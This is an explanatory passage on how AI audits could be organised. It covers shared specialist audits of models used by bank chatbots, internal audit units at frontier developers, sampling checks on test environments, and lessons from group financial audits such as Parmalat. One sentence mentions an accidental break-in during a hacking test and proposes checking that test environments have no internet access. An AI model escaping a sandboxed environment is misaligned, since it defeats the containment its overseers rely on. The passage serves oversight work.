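Suppose 200 banks build customer service chatbots on the same model. If each bank's auditor spent $100,000 testing the model, the total cost would be $20 million. One specialised audit of the model at $1 million, plus $20,000 per bank to check how the bank uses it, would cost $5 million. The developer would also be more willing to show the model's internals to one auditor than to 200.

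For this to work, the specialist's report would have to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and the bank's auditor would check that the bank meets them. The auditor would also test the finished chatbot, because the bank adds its own instructions and documents and decides what the chatbot can do.

The specialist's criteria have to match what the sector auditors need. A bank examiner who read an Illinois audit of a developer's plan for catastrophic risks would learn almost nothing about how often the developer's model misreads a table of fees. Sector regulators would need to agree on a shared list of questions for the specialist, such as how accurately the model uses documents and how the developer announces changes.

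If everyone relies on one audit, its mistakes also affect them all. If ten sector auditors worked independently and each had a 20% chance of finding a fault, the chance that at least one would find it is 89%, slightly better than a single specialist with an 80% chance. Sector auditors should therefore keep doing some of their own tests and report unexpected results to the specialist, who can warn the other users of its audit.

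### Internal audit as a source of evidence

An internal audit unit can prepare evidence for outsiders throughout the year. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare options for how this unit might work at a frontier developer, but they have not tried them out at a company.

A developer that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must already make someone responsible for giving its board assurance about how it manages systemic risk. Gomez and colleagues think internal audit could fill this role. They divide its possible work into three levels:

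| Level | What the auditors might check | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Whether safety filters block harmful answers under attack | Quickly, as attacks and models change | High |
| **Surrounding systems** | Whether the company logs use of unreleased models and protects their weights | More slowly | Medium |
| **Governance** | Whether the right people approve releases and record exceptions | Slowest | Low |

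By one estimate, a major model appeared about every 110 days. At that pace, a developer's annual audit could miss three releases. An annual review might still be enough for governance, but the model and its safeguards would need checks at each release and some continuous monitoring.

Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, in which a chief audit executive inside the company would report to the board and bring in outside specialists when needed. Permanent staff could see the most sensitive records, while the specialists would get narrower access or work in a secure room. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but specialists who see only what the internal team selects may overlook the same problems that team did.

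To help prevent more accidental break-ins like Anthropic's, internal auditors could check before every hacking test that the environment has no internet connection, and keep a record for the outside auditor. Suppose they approve 400 environments in a year and get 20 of them wrong. An outside auditor who rechecks 40 at random has nearly a 90% chance of finding at least one mistake. That takes far less work than rechecking all 400, but it depends on the company keeping enough evidence to recreate each environment and leaving none off the list.

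External AI auditors who rely on a company's internal audits could end up presenting the company's conclusions as their own. Financial auditors can use internal auditors' work, but they have to repeat some of it and rely on it less where the risk or the need for judgment is greater. AI auditors should do the same. They could accept an internal count of test environments after checking a sample, but they should reach their own view on whether a model is dangerous.

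Independence inside the company is also difficult. Gomez and colleagues cite Schuett's earlier warning that it may be hard to preserve in fast-moving companies still led by their founders. The in-house teams promised in the White House accord could have the same problem. A team that answers to the executive who decides when to release models is not an internal audit unit in the usual sense.

### When auditors rely on each other

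Combining audits can leave gaps between them. Suppose a specialist auditor finds that the model behind a bank's chatbot answers correctly 95% of the time when it has the right document. The bank's auditor finds that the chatbot's search tool retrieves the right document 95% of the time. If the model always fails without that document, customers get a correct answer only about 90% of the time. The chatbot misses a 95% target even though both parts meet it, and neither auditor has tested the chatbot as a whole.

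Auditors can also rely on each other without realising it. The specialist might assume that each bank limits what its chatbot can do, while the bank's auditor assumes that the specialist tested those limits. SOC reports partly address this by listing the controls that customers must have in place, but the list helps only if the customer's auditor reads it and checks those controls.

A second auditor may add less protection than it seems to. If each auditor independently misses 20% of faults, only 4% of faults will get past both, but if both depend on the same incomplete log from the developer, they could miss the same 20%. A harmed customer may also find that the specialist, the bank's auditor and the internal audit unit each considered the fault someone else's job.

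Financial auditors have long faced this problem in group audits. When a company has subsidiaries in several countries, a lead auditor gives an opinion on the whole group's accounts, and other auditors, known as component auditors, examine some of the subsidiaries. This arrangement failed at Parmalat, an Italian dairy company that collapsed in 2003. Deloitte, the lead auditor, had relied on Grant Thornton's audit of a Cayman Islands subsidiary that claimed to have almost €4 billion in a bank account that did not exist.

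Under the current international standard, ISA 600, the lead auditor is responsible for the opinion on the whole group and cannot pass that responsibility to a component auditor. The lead auditor has to direct and review the component auditors' work and consider whether they are competent and independent. American rules also let a lead auditor divide responsibility with another firm, but the audit report has to disclose the division and how much of the company the other firm audited.

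Lead auditors also set lower error limits for each part of a group than for the whole group, because errors in the parts can add up. If an error of $20 million would matter to the group, and auditors at four subsidiaries each ignored errors of up to $19 million, the ignored errors could total $76 million.

AI audits could borrow much of this. For each use of AI, one auditor should be responsible for the overall conclusion, even if specialists do most of the testing. For the bank's chatbot, this would be the bank examiner. The examiner would set stricter targets for the model and the search tool, have someone test them together, and state in the published conclusion which parts other auditors had examined. The examiner would also need at least one adviser who understood the specialists' work well enough to challenge it.

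The comparison doesn't hold for access. A parent company controls its subsidiaries and can usually order them to open their books to the lead auditor, but a bank doesn't control the developer of the model behind its chatbot. A very large bank might negotiate access for its auditors when it signs the contract, but a small one would probably have to accept the developer's standard terms unless the law gave its examiner a right to see the specialist's full report.
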